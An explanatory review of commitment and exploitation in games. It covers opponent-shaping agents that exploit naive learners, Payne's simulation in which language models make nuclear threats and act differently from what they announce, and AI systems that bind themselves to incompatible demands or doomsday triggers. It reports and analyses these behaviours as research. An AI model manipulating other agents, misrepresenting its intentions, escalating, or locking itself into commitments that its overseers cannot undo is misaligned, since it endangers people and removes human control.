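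*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a planner facing any no-regret learner can secure an average payoff as close as it likes to what it would get by moving first and committing. In Chicken, for example, if Row holds in every round, Column gets 1 less by holding than by yielding, which adds to its regret. A no-regret learner can therefore hold in only a vanishing share of rounds, so Row averages close to 4 without having to announce or prove its commitment.

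The proof assumes that the learner has no action that another action always matches or beats. The prisoner's dilemma violates this assumption, because defecting beats cooperating in any single round. For the same reason, a no-regret learner is safe from Press and Dyson's extortioner. The learner measures regret as if the opponent would have made the same moves regardless, so it drifts towards defecting and both players earn about 1. Extortion requires an opponent that notices how its own overall strategy affects its long-run score.

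A planner can sometimes earn more than the first-mover payoff by changing its behaviour partway through. Deng and colleagues give this example, with the planner's payoff first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner can get at most 0 from any fixed strategy. Suppose instead that it plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second, against a learner that favours whichever action has the best total so far. The learner first settles on Left. After the switch, Left soon looks bad and Middle would be best, but Middle's total from the first half is so low that the learner plays Right until almost the end. The planner earns 0 per round in the first half and 2 per round in the second, for an average of 1.

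A learner can defend against this by having no swap regret. For each of its actions, such a learner also checks whether a different action would have done better in the rounds where it chose that one. Deng and colleagues show that the planner can't average more than the first-mover payoff against a no-swap-regret learner. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner with only two actions, so Row can't get more than 4 in Chicken.

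The planner also has to know which strategy to commit to, and that depends on the learner's payoffs. Discovering the right commitment through play can take a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of actions, according to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023). The guarantee also does not carry over unchanged to games with more than one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the planner gets less than the first-mover payoff.

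### Agents that shape an opponent's learning

Recent work trains AI agents to find such plans themselves. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its moves partly to influence what the other agent learns. The usual victim is a naive learner, which improves its own strategy as if its opponent's strategy were fixed.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested opponent shaping with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. The learner updated after every game of 20 rounds, and the shaper updated only after every five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners ended in mutual defection, with a payoff of 1 each. A shaper playing against a naive learner earned 3.96, close to the maximum, while the learner earned 0.10. In Chicken, pairs of naive learners settled on one equilibrium or the other. The shaper learned early to stop swerving, and earned 2.98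 to the learner's 1.01.

A learner that earns 0.10 does worse than if it always defected, which can't happen to a player that adapts fully to a fixed extortioner. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, show why it can happen here. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their agent got a naive learner to cooperate in 92.9 per cent of rounds while itself cooperating in only 16.4 per cent. When they replayed the games with the agent's final strategy fixed from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent. The agent had exploited the learner by changing its strategy over time, following a fixed update rule that Lee and colleagues had trained beforehand.

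When two shapers play each other, both may fail to yield. In Lee and colleagues' Chicken tournament, two older shaping programs, trained only against naive learners, drove straight. The new agent did not yield to them, so most of those rounds ended in a crash.

Two of Press and Dyson's extortioners end in mutual defection because neither can adjust to the other, but two extortioners that are still learning can move towards cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) first trained an agent to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and respond to it. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it, and the second learned to extort the first. When they trained two such extortioners against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more.

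Language models not trained for these games vary in how easy they are to exploit. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had several small open models play against the four programs from the student experiment. Models trained mainly to follow instructions were often reluctant to retaliate. Jung and colleagues count this as a vulnerability, although cooperating earns the most against a fixed extortioner. Models trained to reason at length tended to go for immediate gains, but several cooperated more after a brief reminder to maximise their total over all rounds.

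A fixed policy can also protect its owner without extorting anyone. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made language models greedy, and that these models could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that was too cooperative. They then used a shaping method to train an agent that cooperates but punishes greed, and froze it. A naive learner training against the frozen agent failed to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

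## Automated nuclear retaliation and language models in simulated crises

A learning program finds out what a fixed policy will do by playing against it many times. Nobody can learn about nuclear retaliation that way, so a threat to retaliate has to convince the other side before anyone has tested it. The threat is weak because retaliation restores nothing once an attack has destroyed a country, and the leaders who would order it may be dead. An attacker who counts on this may see an advantage in striking the leadership first. During the Cold War, Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, so that retaliation would follow even if the leaders were dead.

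### What Perimeter did

Perimeter entered service in January 1985. Russia has never published the system's design, and most of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers and engineers. In the usual account, a launch would have gone through five steps.

1. In a crisis, the high command switched the system on and so gave permission in advance for a launch. In peacetime the system stayed dormant.
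2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory: ground shocks, flashes of light, radioactivity and jumps in air pressure.
3. If the readings pointed to a nuclear attack, the system checked its links to the General Staff. While those links worked, the decision stayed with the commanders there.
4. If the links were dead, the authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
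5. If the officers went ahead, they fired command missiles, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these flew over the country, they sent launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

The system would automatically detect an attack, check the links and pass on the orders. People switched it on and, in this account, also made the final decision.

Accounts differ on the officers' role. In some, Perimeter sends a pre-entered order by itself once its sensors detect an attack. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, and former insiders report that the leadership rejected it. Outsiders can't verify this or tell how Russia has changed the system since. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

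If there were officers in the bunker, an attacker could hope that they would refuse to launch, but it could not bargain with them. They would also have known that their country had just been hit and that their superiors were probably dead. Their position is much like that of Schelling's messenger, who is sent too far away to receive new instructions. The United States also had command missiles, but Perimeter was unusual because its sensors could move the launch decision from the generals to a bunker crew or perhaps to a machine.

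### Doomsday machines and secrecy

The American strategist Herman Kahn had described a more extreme device, the doomsday machine, in 1960. In his thought experiment, a country buries a device that can kill everyone on Earth and connects it to a computer and a network of sensors. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode on the country's territory, the computer sets off the device, and nobody can stop it. Kahn wanted to show what planners would choose if they cared only about making a deterrent frightening and certain, and he didn't recommend building one. The machine beats any real weapon on both counts, but its owner can't control it, and a single failure kills everybody.

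Another objection, which Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) made famous, is that automated retaliation can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. In the film, a rogue American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union, which has built a doomsday machine but not yet announced it. Because the Americans don't know about the machine, it doesn't prevent the attack, and it then destroys the world.

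The real Soviet Union also kept its retaliation system, Perimeter, secret. The American public first read about it in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, so it probably achieved little as a threat during the Cold War. Some of the people who worked on Perimeter have described another purpose that didn't require publicity. A Soviet leader warned of incoming missiles would have had only minutes to launch before they arrived. If he knew that his country would still retaliate after a real attack, he could wait to see whether the warning was true. On this account, Perimeter was mainly a protection against a hasty Soviet launch, and it may even have lowered the risk of a mistaken war.

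### When automatic retaliation is worth the risk

Suppose an automatic system lowers the yearly chance of an attack from *a* to *b* but adds a yearly chance *f* of launching by mistake. If an attack would cost the country *A* and a mistaken launch would cost it *M*, the system pays only if

(*a* − *b*) × *A* > *f* × *M*.

A mistaken launch would probably lead to the same nuclear war as an attack, because the other side would retaliate. If the two losses are equal, the system has to prevent more wars than it starts to be worth having. The table uses a false-launch risk of 0.1 per cent a year.

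| Yearly chance of attack without the system | Share of attacks the system must prevent to break even |
|---|---|
| **1%** | 10% |
| **0.2%** | 50% |
| **0.1%** | 100% |
| **0.05%** | It cannot break even |

If an automated retaliation system has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false launch each year, the chance of at least one false launch over 30 years is 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3 per cent. If two hostile powers each run such a system, the chance that at least one launches by mistake is almost 6 per cent, and that launch would be a real attack on the other power.

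Nobody knows the true values, but a government that thinks war is likely will find automation easier to justify. Automation can prevent only so many attacks, however, because a threat can deter without being certain. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 from a strike that went unanswered and lose 20 if retaliation followed. If the probability of retaliation is *r*, the strike is worth (1 − *r*) − 20*r*, which is positive only if *r* is below 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If surviving submarines already make retaliation 90 per cent likely, raising this to 99 per cent doesn't change the attacker's decision. Automation matters when an attacker believes that a strike would almost certainly prevent retaliation, for example by killing the few people who could order it.

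The formula also favors automation by assuming that an attack would be equally harmful with or without the system. Surviving leaders might answer a small or accidental attack with a small one, or not at all, while a machine with a fixed response would turn it into a full-scale war.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre, suspected a false alarm and waited for other evidence of an attack instead of immediately passing the warning up the chain of command. None arrived, because the satellites had picked up sunlight on high clouds.

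Petrov later explained that a real first strike would hardly consist of five missiles, and that he did not trust the new system. Neither reason came from the satellite data. The rarity of real attacks is another reason to distrust such an alarm. If a warning system gives one serious false alarm every ten years, and real attacks come once in a thousand years, only one alarm in 101 is real, so a program that launched at every alarm would almost always be wrong. To reduce the risk of a false launch to 0.1 per cent a year, a further check would have to catch 99 of every 100 false alarms.

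An automated system can also include checks against false alarms. Perimeter, as usually described, required explosions on Soviet soil and lost communication with the General Staff, so the sunlight on clouds that caused Petrov's false alarm would not have set it off. Petrov had no authority to launch, and his superiors might also have doubted the report. He contributed by judging a situation that the designers of the warning system had not foreseen. But the same freedom to judge would let an officer hold back after a real attack, and the threat is weaker because an attacker may count on that.

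### Proposals for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that the United States should consider its own automated retaliation system. The American command network dates from a period when Soviet missiles took long enough to arrive that the president had time to react. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and military uses of AI shorten that time. Lowther and McGiffin feared that a president might no longer have time to make a considered decision and transmit the order. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarised their solution as giving AI control over the launch button.

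This argument is about speed, but Perimeter could wait for explosions because its purpose was to make retaliation possible afterwards. A system that has to respond before the missiles land must rely on early warning data, the kind that was wrong in 1983. An American system that waited for explosions would avoid most false alarms, but the shorter flight times would then be a weaker reason for letting a machine decide, because any surviving forces could wait for a person's order.

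O'Brien (2019) replied within a month, in *Whither Skynet?*, that automated nuclear retaliation should remain "a dead issue". Governments can also secure retaliation without a machine. British prime ministers leave sealed letters aboard the country's missile submarines, telling the commander what to do if an attack has wiped out the government. The letters keep a person in charge of the launch, so a satellite report alone cannot trigger it.

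Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them, which is consistent with Hammond and colleagues' argument. However, surveys measure how people judge hypothetical threats. They can't show that a government would have attacked without the threat, and on the calculation above, a more credible threat is worth its risks only if it prevents attacks.

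### Law and pledges on human control

The United States has moved away from the proposal. In Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, is headed "Sense of Congress" and is more a statement of policy than a ban. It allows AI in early warning and strategic communications, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision. AI could therefore produce the alarm, as Oko did, as long as a person still decided how to respond.

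Congress is considering a stricter rule. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill in June that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The bill would still let the military use AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Gillibrand had proposed to forbid. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared House and Senate bills in mid-October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, the full House had passed its bill, but only the committee had approved the Senate text.

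The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* documents that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty have made some commitment to human control. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases. The Pentagon's 2012 definition requires a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. With a human "on the loop", a weapon can act by itself unless the operator steps in. Perimeter fits neither definition well, because its duty officers would have authorised a launch without selecting the targets.

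China and the United States have made three relevant statements.

- **November 2024.** Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such agreement between the two countries, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, and followed months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks.
- **September 2026.** Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
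- **November 2026.** After another meeting, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. His remarks, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), do not mention nuclear weapons. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

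These are promises, and neither government can inspect the other's launch software to see whether it is keeping them. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions and no active discussions among the major nuclear powers about how to enforce the principle. Governments do have a reason to comply, because secretly automating an arsenal after such a pledge would risk false launches without adding any deterrence. This reason is not decisive, though, since the Soviet leadership accepted a similar trade-off with Perimeter.

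### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Armed forces already use AI to support decisions, and researchers have begun to test how language models reason about escalation. Payne describes two studies from 2024 as forerunners. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

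Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, then ran a longer simulation called Project Kahn. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced its intentions, and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The action could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The side that chose the more violent action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points ended the game.

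At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and both did so in 20 of the 21. In 16 games at least one side threatened the enemy's cities or went further. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, but he counts every action from a single tactical strike upwards, and two of the higher options are threats. Nuclear weapons may therefore have been used in fewer games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for nuclear threats.

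The next table shows how often each model did roughly what it had announced.

| Model | Acted as announced | Went further | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |

Payne found that Claude did what it had announced when little was at stake and went further at nuclear levels. Of its most violent actions, 60 per cent exceeded the announcement and none fell short. But these figures appear to group turns by the action Claude took. If so, a nuclear threat that Claude didn't carry out would count among the milder actions, 13 per cent of which fell short of the announcement.

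The threats seldom worked. The opponent moved to a less violent option after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 18 per cent of actions at or above a tactical strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest choice any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times.

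All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and the simulation's accident rule raised it to the maximum. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of such an accident, and the opponent was never told that the escalation was unintended. In one of these two games, GPT-5.2 had threatened a nuclear strike but made only a conventional attack. On the next turn, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats and predicted another conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule raised to all-out war.

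Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, usually after showing restraint that its opponents learned to exploit. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used far more extreme threats. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. A model that seems restrained in one test may therefore behave very differently when it expects to lose permanently on the next turn.

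### What the simulations leave open

Much of the aggression may come from the rules of the game. Territory went to the side that escalated further, and one side's gain was always the other's loss, so a model that conceded lost points and got nothing in return. A threat against cities earned its full score only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded nuclear use. The written scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the models read that backing down would make their allies defect, and in another, that the side striking first would probably survive and dominate. The absence of concessions is therefore weak evidence about how the same models would act if compromise could benefit both sides.

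No model could commit itself, because each could choose again on every turn, whatever it had announced, and had no way to install a rule like Perimeter's. The announcements were also poor threats because, in Payne's detailed description of the procedure, the opponent saw them only after both sides had acted, though another passage calls them a channel of communication within the turn. Under the detailed description, a threat could affect later turns but not the one it concerned. Project Kahn tests reputation and bluffing, but it can't show whether automated retaliation would deter a language model or anyone else.

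Payne concludes that mutual credibility can speed up a conflict, partly because two copies of Claude, which found each other highly credible, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended their game by the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible and played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. Each pair played only one game, so the difference could be chance. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the effect of credibility depends on whether a player is known for attacking or for holding back.

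Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, so he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. He also expected newer models to soon replace the three he tested. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range of situations, including nuclear proliferation and arms control.

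The results also provide little evidence about who would launch a weapon. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He expects models to influence the advice that human strategists receive, and RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise argues that their main effect is on how people think about escalation. The pledges on human control don't rule out this influence, since a president could make every decision personally and still rely on a model's assessment of the enemy. Games between models can't measure how much a leader would rely on it. To measure that, researchers would have to give human players a model's advice under a deadline and count how often they rejected it.

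## Two AI systems that lock in incompatible demands

The models in Payne's simulation could choose again on every turn. Systems that can bind themselves face a different danger, because each may do so before finding out that the other has done the same. In an example from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), two AI systems want the same resource, and each can hand the negotiation to a successor that will demand 60 per cent of it and can't settle for less. Each system needs time to verify what the other has done. If both hand over the negotiation within that time, their successors will demand 120 per cent of the resource between them.

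### The commitment races argument

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that capable agents could stumble into such outcomes because each has a reason to commit quickly. His argument concerns what he calls consequentialists, agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about, so it won't refuse a bad deal merely because someone forced it to choose between that deal and something worse. The argument has five steps.

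1. A consequentialist will threaten another agent if it expects the target to give in and not retaliate.
2. It will also give in to a credible threat, if giving in costs less than the harm.
3. Concern for reputation usually prevents both. A child who expects more bullying later won't hand over their lunch money. But reputation may count for too little when the stakes are very high.
4. Whoever commits first can then largely control what the other does, so each wants to commit as early as possible.
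5. An agent that commits early knows less when it does so. Two agents may each commit in ignorance of the other, and lock in an outcome that is disastrous for both.

"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, which can differ from the order of events. Suppose that on Monday system A works out from B's code that B will bind itself on Friday to demand 60 per cent. If A is still free to choose, it will settle for 40, although B hasn't done anything yet. A would have done better to bind itself before studying B. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early in its own thinking, before it works out what others will do, even though working that out would reveal a clash. Kokotajlo adds that an agent can make a set of commitments all at once by becoming updateless, which means following the policy that looked best before it received its current information.

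Kokotajlo answers three objections. One is that such agents would surely see the bad outcome coming and choose a better commitment. He replies that they will weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the benefit of committing sooner, and that the benefit of committing sooner will push them to commit before they are as wise as they could be. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take a growing pot of money or pass it to the other. Both gain if they keep passing, but each would like to take the pot just before the other does.

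Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, so they may be rare among AI systems too. Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt this. A program can bind itself permanently by altering its own code, and it can convince others of this more easily than a person could. Some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people are, and they may care less about reputation, especially if they don't expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. People also do fight, particularly where no authority can restrain them, so behaving no worse than people is a low standard.

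The last objection is that an agent foolish enough to commit before thinking would also fall for other arguments to act before it's too late, and would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it. His replies show that a race is possible but not that it is likely, and he says he isn't certain the problem is a big one. The argument depends heavily on the second step, which people who think capable agents would not race usually reject, since committing first gains nothing against an agent that refuses threats.

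### Whether to bind oneself without looking

The Chicken payoffs from earlier show when a player gains by hurrying to commit. Row has to decide whether to bind itself to hold without knowing whether Column has already done so. Suppose that if only one is bound, the other finds out in time and yields, and that if neither is bound, they agree to both yield and get 3 each.

Binding oneself then has the same payoff as holding in the ordinary game, and staying free has the same payoff as yielding. So, as in the earlier calculation, binding is better whenever the chance that Column is already bound is below one half.

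If neither system can see the other's choice, they make this choice simultaneously. In the equilibrium where each randomizes, both bind themselves in a quarter of cases. Each gets 2 on average, but would have gotten 3 if neither had been able to bind itself.

If Row is pessimistic about what will happen when neither side is bound yet, waiting is worth less, so Row should take a greater risk.

| What Row expects if it waits and Column is not yet bound | Row's payoff in that case | Binding pays if the chance that Column is already bound is below |
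|---|---|---|
| **Both agree to yield** | 3 | 1/2 |
| **They toss coins, as in the random equilibrium** | 2 | 2/3 |
| **Column binds itself next** | 1 | 3/4 |

The last row of the table describes a race to commit. If Row is sure that Column will bind itself at the next opportunity, Row does better to bind itself now, even if Column has probably already done so.

Faster verification makes it less likely that both systems lock in incompatible demands, but a rush to commit first can cancel this benefit. Suppose each system picks a random moment within an hour and binds itself then, unless it has already seen the other do so. If verification takes six minutes, both bind themselves when their chosen moments fall within six minutes of each other, which happens 19 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²). If the rush to be first leads both to choose moments within the first ten minutes, the figure rises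 to 84 per cent (1 − 0.4²).

### Two fair rules that demand too much

Two systems can also fight when each demands only what it considers fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

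Both solutions are rules for choosing a fair agreement. To see how they differ, suppose A and B must divide one unit of a resource, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A values every part of the unit equally, so its gain equals its share. B has no use for more than half a unit, so its gain equals its share up to one half and then stops rising.

The **Nash solution** is the division that maximizes the product of the two gains. If A gets a share *x* of at least one half, the product is *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is one half. Giving A less than one half would waste the difference, because B can't use it. Each therefore gets one half.

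The **Kalai-Smorodinsky solution** gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. A could gain at most 1 and B at most one half. The fractions are equal when *x* = (1 − *x*) ÷ ½, so A gets two thirds and B gets one third.

| | A's demand | B's demand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both use the Nash solution** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Both use the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
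| **Each uses the rule that favours itself** | 2/3 | 1/2 | 7/6 |
| **Each uses the rule that favours the other** | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 |

Each side has a respectable argument. If B could use the whole unit, both rules would give it one half. The limit on what B can use rules out only agreements that give B more than half, which neither rule would have chosen. B can argue that losing options nobody would have picked shouldn't reduce its share, a principle the Nash solution satisfies. A can reply that if new options let A gain at least as much as before at every level of B's gain, and the most B could gain stays the same, A shouldn't end up worse off. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies this principle, but the Nash solution can violate it. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares the two rules on principles of this kind and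 lists several that both satisfy. Both rules avoid waste, treat the parties alike and give the same answer whatever units each party uses to measure its gains.

The disagreement can arise without self-interest. If each system's designers had chosen between the two rules by coin toss long before the systems met, there would still be a one-in-four chance that A had the rule that favours A and B had the rule that favours B.

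A moderate demand from one side does not prevent conflict either. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents negotiate over which values to build into a successor. One will demand 50 per cent of the influence no matter what. The other will demand 80 per cent and trigger a doomsday device if refused. The first agent refuses, so the second triggers the device.

### Economic models of the same failure

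Economists studied incompatible commitments long before AI researchers did. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, asked whether rational bargainers would risk making them. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, reproduces his main results in a slightly simpler model. Two bargainers simultaneously announce what share of a unit they demand. If the demands are compatible, both get what they asked for and split anything left over. If not, each privately learns its penalty for backing down. With probability *q* the penalty is prohibitive, so the bargainer is stuck, and otherwise there is no penalty. Each then decides whether to stand firm or accept what the other offered. If both stand firm, both get nothing.

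Suppose *q* is 20 per cent and both bargainers plan to demand half. If one raises its demand to 60 per cent, four cases are possible.

| Who is stuck | Probability | Share for the one who demanded 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **Both** | 4% | 0% |
| **Only the one who demanded 60%** | 16% | 60% |
| **Only the one who demanded 50%** | 16% | 50% |
| **Neither** | 64% | 55% |

In the last case both back down. Each takes what the other offered, and they split the remaining tenth. The more aggressive bargainer averages 52.8 per cent, more than the 50 per cent it would get from an equal split, so an agreement on equal shares isn't stable. The two can settle into an equilibrium in which both demand 60 per cent, as in DiGiovanni's example. Their demands then remain incompatible 4 per cent of the time, and each averages 48 per cent.

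Dutta proves that whenever *q*, the probability that a commitment holds, is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. When *q* is high, equilibria without this risk typically exist as well, because a bargainer who asks for more will probably face an opponent who can't back down. Unreliable commitments are therefore more certain to tempt bargainers into demanding too much. They also do less damage, because disagreement requires that neither side can back down, which happens with probability *q*².

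These results depend on backing down carrying either no penalty or a prohibitive one. Dutta also considers a penalty that can fall anywhere in a range and is the same for both bargainers, who learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. Disagreement then disappears, because demanding more backfires: it leaves the opponent less to gain from conceding and so makes the opponent more likely to stand firm. A politician who has made a public promise may be in this position, since the embarrassment of breaking it can range from slight to severe. Software is probably closer to the all-or-nothing case, because an owner either can change a deployed program or can't.

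Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) reached a bleaker result. In their model, a bargainer pays a small cost to attempt a commitment. Ellingsen and Miettinen eliminate every strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does, and repeat this until no such strategies remain. If attempts never fail, three outcomes are left: the first bargainer takes everything, the second takes everything, or the two conflict with high probability. If each attempt succeeds only with probability *q*, the one remaining outcome is conflict with probability *q*², so commitments that hold 90 per cent of the time lead to conflict 81 per cent of the time.

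A small chance that attempts to commit will fail makes conflict more likely. Suppose the opponent is trying to commit to taking everything. If such attempts never fail, a counter-commitment costs money and gains nothing, so it's best to give in. If they sometimes fail, a bargainer who has also committed will occasionally win everything, which makes the attempt worthwhile when the cost is low enough. Moderate demands are also unstable. A bargainer who faces a firm demand for half can accept the other half without paying to commit, but an opponent who expects this would do better to demand everything.

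Dutta objects that in this model, a failed commitment forces the bargainer to back down, even if the opponent is backing down too. A bargainer who could choose would stand firm on seeing the opponent give way. When an AI system's commitment fails, its owner usually regains a free choice, so Crawford's assumption seems more realistic here.

Other models change how long or how firmly a commitment holds. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random times and bargainers can make new ones, which leads to a war of attrition where the parties eventually agree, but only after a delay. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* shows that as both sides' power to commit shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches a version of the Nash solution that allows for unequal bargaining power. This supports limiting how firmly AI systems can bind themselves, if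 anyone can enforce the limit.

With more than two parties, the voting rule matters. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies players who can declare that they will reject any proposal below some threshold. It finds that a wasteful equilibrium always exists if everyone has to agree, but that every equilibrium is efficient if a majority is enough. This is likely because a majority can leave out a player who has demanded too much. Two AI systems dividing something between them can't do this, since each needs the other's consent.

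### Learning agents with different norms

In the economic models, bargainers deliberately demand too much. Stastny and colleagues tested whether AI agents would also fail to agree when each was trained to cooperate by a different standard. They trained pairs of agents separately and then had agents from different pairs play each other, much as two companies might build negotiating systems without consulting each other.

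One of their games is a repeated version of the following, with Row's payoff first.

| | Column plays B | Column plays S |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players want to match, but they disagree about whether to match on B or S, and three reasonable principles lead to three different agreements. Matching on B gives the highest total payoff, 5 instead of 4. Matching on S is better for whichever player gets less. Tossing a shared coin to choose between B and S gives Row 3 and Column 1.5 on average, which is the Nash bargaining solution.

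Agents from different pairs usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and another game with one obvious way to cooperate. In games like the one above, performance fell slightly when agents followed the same principle and sharply when they followed different principles.

In a more elaborate game, a disagreement about fairness led to conflict, as in Kokotajlo's example of a war but on a smaller scale. Two agents move around a grid collecting coins. One kind of coin can only be collected by both agents together and benefits one of them more, while either agent can collect the other kind alone. An agent trained to maximise the total payoff always goes for the shared coin. An agent trained to limit inequality sometimes lets the disadvantaged player take a coin alone. Both kinds of agent were built to cooperate but to punish cheating, and they punished some of their opponent's attempts at fairness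 as cheating.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept either principle. Each agent checks whether its opponent is cheating or following a different principle. It punishes only cheating. If the opponent is following a different principle, the agent picks again from the principles it accepts. In the next table, 1 is the best possible result by one of the two principles and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate.

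| First agent accepts | Second agent accepts only the highest total | Second agent accepts only less inequality | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the highest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Only less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Opposed principles did severe damage in one arrangement, where the score was 0.12, and almost none in the other, where it was 0.92. The explanation is probably the same as in the division between A and B, where the two rules clash only if each side holds the one that favours it. Making just one agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was.

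An agent that accepts either principle is at a disadvantage, because it ends up following the inequality rule whenever its opponent accepts nothing else. A developer who expects to meet flexible agents therefore has a reason to build an inflexible one. Stastny and colleagues also prove that when two agents refuse to be exploited and follow different principles, each can get at most the smaller of the amounts that the two principles would give it. In the division between A and B, A gets at most one half and B at most one third, so at least a sixth of the unit is wasted. This limit holds even if the agents can talk to each other first.

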